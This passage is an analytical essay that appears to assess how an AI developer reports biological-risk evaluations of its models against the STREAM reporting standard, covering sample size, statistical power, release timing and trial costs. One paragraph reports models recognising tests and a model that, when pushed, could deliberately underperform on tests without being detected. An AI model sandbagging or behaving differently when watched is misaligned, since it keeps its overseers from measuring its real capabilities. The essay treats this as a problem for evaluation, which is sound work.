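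One such experiment, the exercise on protecting crops from a hypothetical disease, informed Anthropic's conclusion that Mythos 5.1 is below CB-2. It used five teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert in using language models, to test whether such teams could match leading specialists. The table applies five of the questions a reader should ask.

| What to look for | What Anthropic reports | What follows |
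|---|---|---|
| Sample | Two teams with plant disease specialists, three with general microbiologists | One unusually good team can change the result |
| Comparison group | All five teams had the model | The exercise can't show how far behind the generalists would have been without it |
| Effort to draw out ability | 16 hours of work with expert help, mostly on an early version without safeguards | Anthropic suspects that this version was weaker than the final one, so the model's help may look too small |
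| Statistical power | Specialist teams scored slightly higher | Even if both had come top, chance alone would produce that ranking one time in ten |
| Result that would change the decision | Graders couldn't reliably tell specialists' work from generalists' | Anthropic still concluded that the model was below CB-2 |

With one more specialist team, the probability of every specialist team outperforming every team in the other group by chance would have been 1 in 20, so a statistically significant result would have been possible. Without that team, the exercise could not have shown convincingly that specialists were better, so a failure to find a difference is weak evidence that none exists.

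The last row matters most. Anthropic agrees with the organisers that the generalists "largely overcome the expertise gap", which seems to point towards substitution. Mythos 5.1 also did better than three quarters of the 57 human participants on an RNA design test, a result Anthropic had decided in advance to treat as notable. Anthropic nevertheless based its conclusion on weaknesses its expert testers described, such as the model's lack of original ideas and its tendency to overlook how errors build up over a long project. The conclusion may well be correct, since designing a sequence is a small part of developing a weapon and the crop specialists kept a slight advantage. But readers can't tell what the experts would have had to report for Anthropic to reach the opposite conclusion. STREAM therefore recommends that developers state what would have proved their conclusion wrong and whether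 they registered those conditions before testing.

STREAM also asks developers to report the number of test runs, a measure of uncertainty, and the details of any change to a published test. Anthropic's recent update to its version of the Virology Capabilities Test shows why these details matter. Claude Opus 5 scored higher than Mythos 5 on the old version (0.59 to 0.56), but Mythos 5 scored higher on the new one (0.59 to 0.55). Anthropic doesn't consider these differences meaningful, and a reader who knows the order reversed can see why a gap of 0.03 or 0.04 between models shouldn't change a risk estimate.

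Evidence about effort is becoming harder to interpret because models may recognise tests. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the successors to the 5.1 models in November. Help Net Security reports that both new models suspected they were in a test more often than any other recent Claude model, and that Anthropic finds this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected. This doesn't show that Astra does so unprompted, but it weakens claims that a model can't do something more than claims that it can, because hiding an ability is easier than faking a working exploit.

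Some of this reporting is now part of legal compliance in Europe. *STREAM (ChemBio)* describes tests for dangerous capabilities as a key component of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Under the Code, developers of the most capable models should also do risk modelling, which means working out how a systemic risk could lead to harm. Anthropic has a separate compliance framework for the Code and for a Californian law, and uses outside evaluators as part of it.

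### Why developers report less than readers want

Developers release models faster than anyone can run a large trial. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on September 1, Opus 5.5 on September 22 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9. An eight-week laboratory trial like Active Site's, started the day Mythos 5.1 came out, would have ended five weeks after the release of Opus 5.5. *STREAM (ChemBio)* acknowledges that several teams often have to test a model and review the results under intense time pressure, which makes mistakes more likely. It asks developers to report how long they had to interpret the results before release.

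Trials are also expensive. The sessions Active Site offered add up to nearly 24,000 participant-hours. At a hypothetical wage of $25 an hour, paying the participants would cost almost $600,000, before any spending on laboratories, materials and staff.

Anthropic says it may skip uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier, because the results would be unlikely to change its risk assessment. It may also spend less time determining whether a model has crossed a threshold if the matching safeguards are already in place. Both policies make sense for a developer deciding how to release a model, but a modeller could still use a trial that wouldn't change Anthropic's decision to estimate how large the uplift is. A developer that takes precautions early therefore has less reason to produce the measurements that outsiders need.

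Developers who skip trials also have to rely on comparing each model with the one before it. Anthropic concludes that Opus 5.5 is below CB-2 partly because it found only modest differences from Mythos 5.1. If each of five successive models raised success at some step by two percentage points, every comparison would show a modest change, but the total increase would be ten points. Comparing each new model with a fixed older one would reveal the accumulated change, and an occasional trial would measure how that change affects what people can do with the models.

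Secrecy is sometimes justified, because a detailed description of a biological test could help someone misuse a model, and measures of research speed are commercially sensitive. For details that could enable misuse, *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends that developers give the information to an independent organisation and publish a statement from it. METR played a similar role in its review of Anthropic's February report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that the reviewers saw a draft of an internal review and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, and received answers to more than two dozen questions. METR also tried to mark each place where its conclusions depended on non-public evidence.
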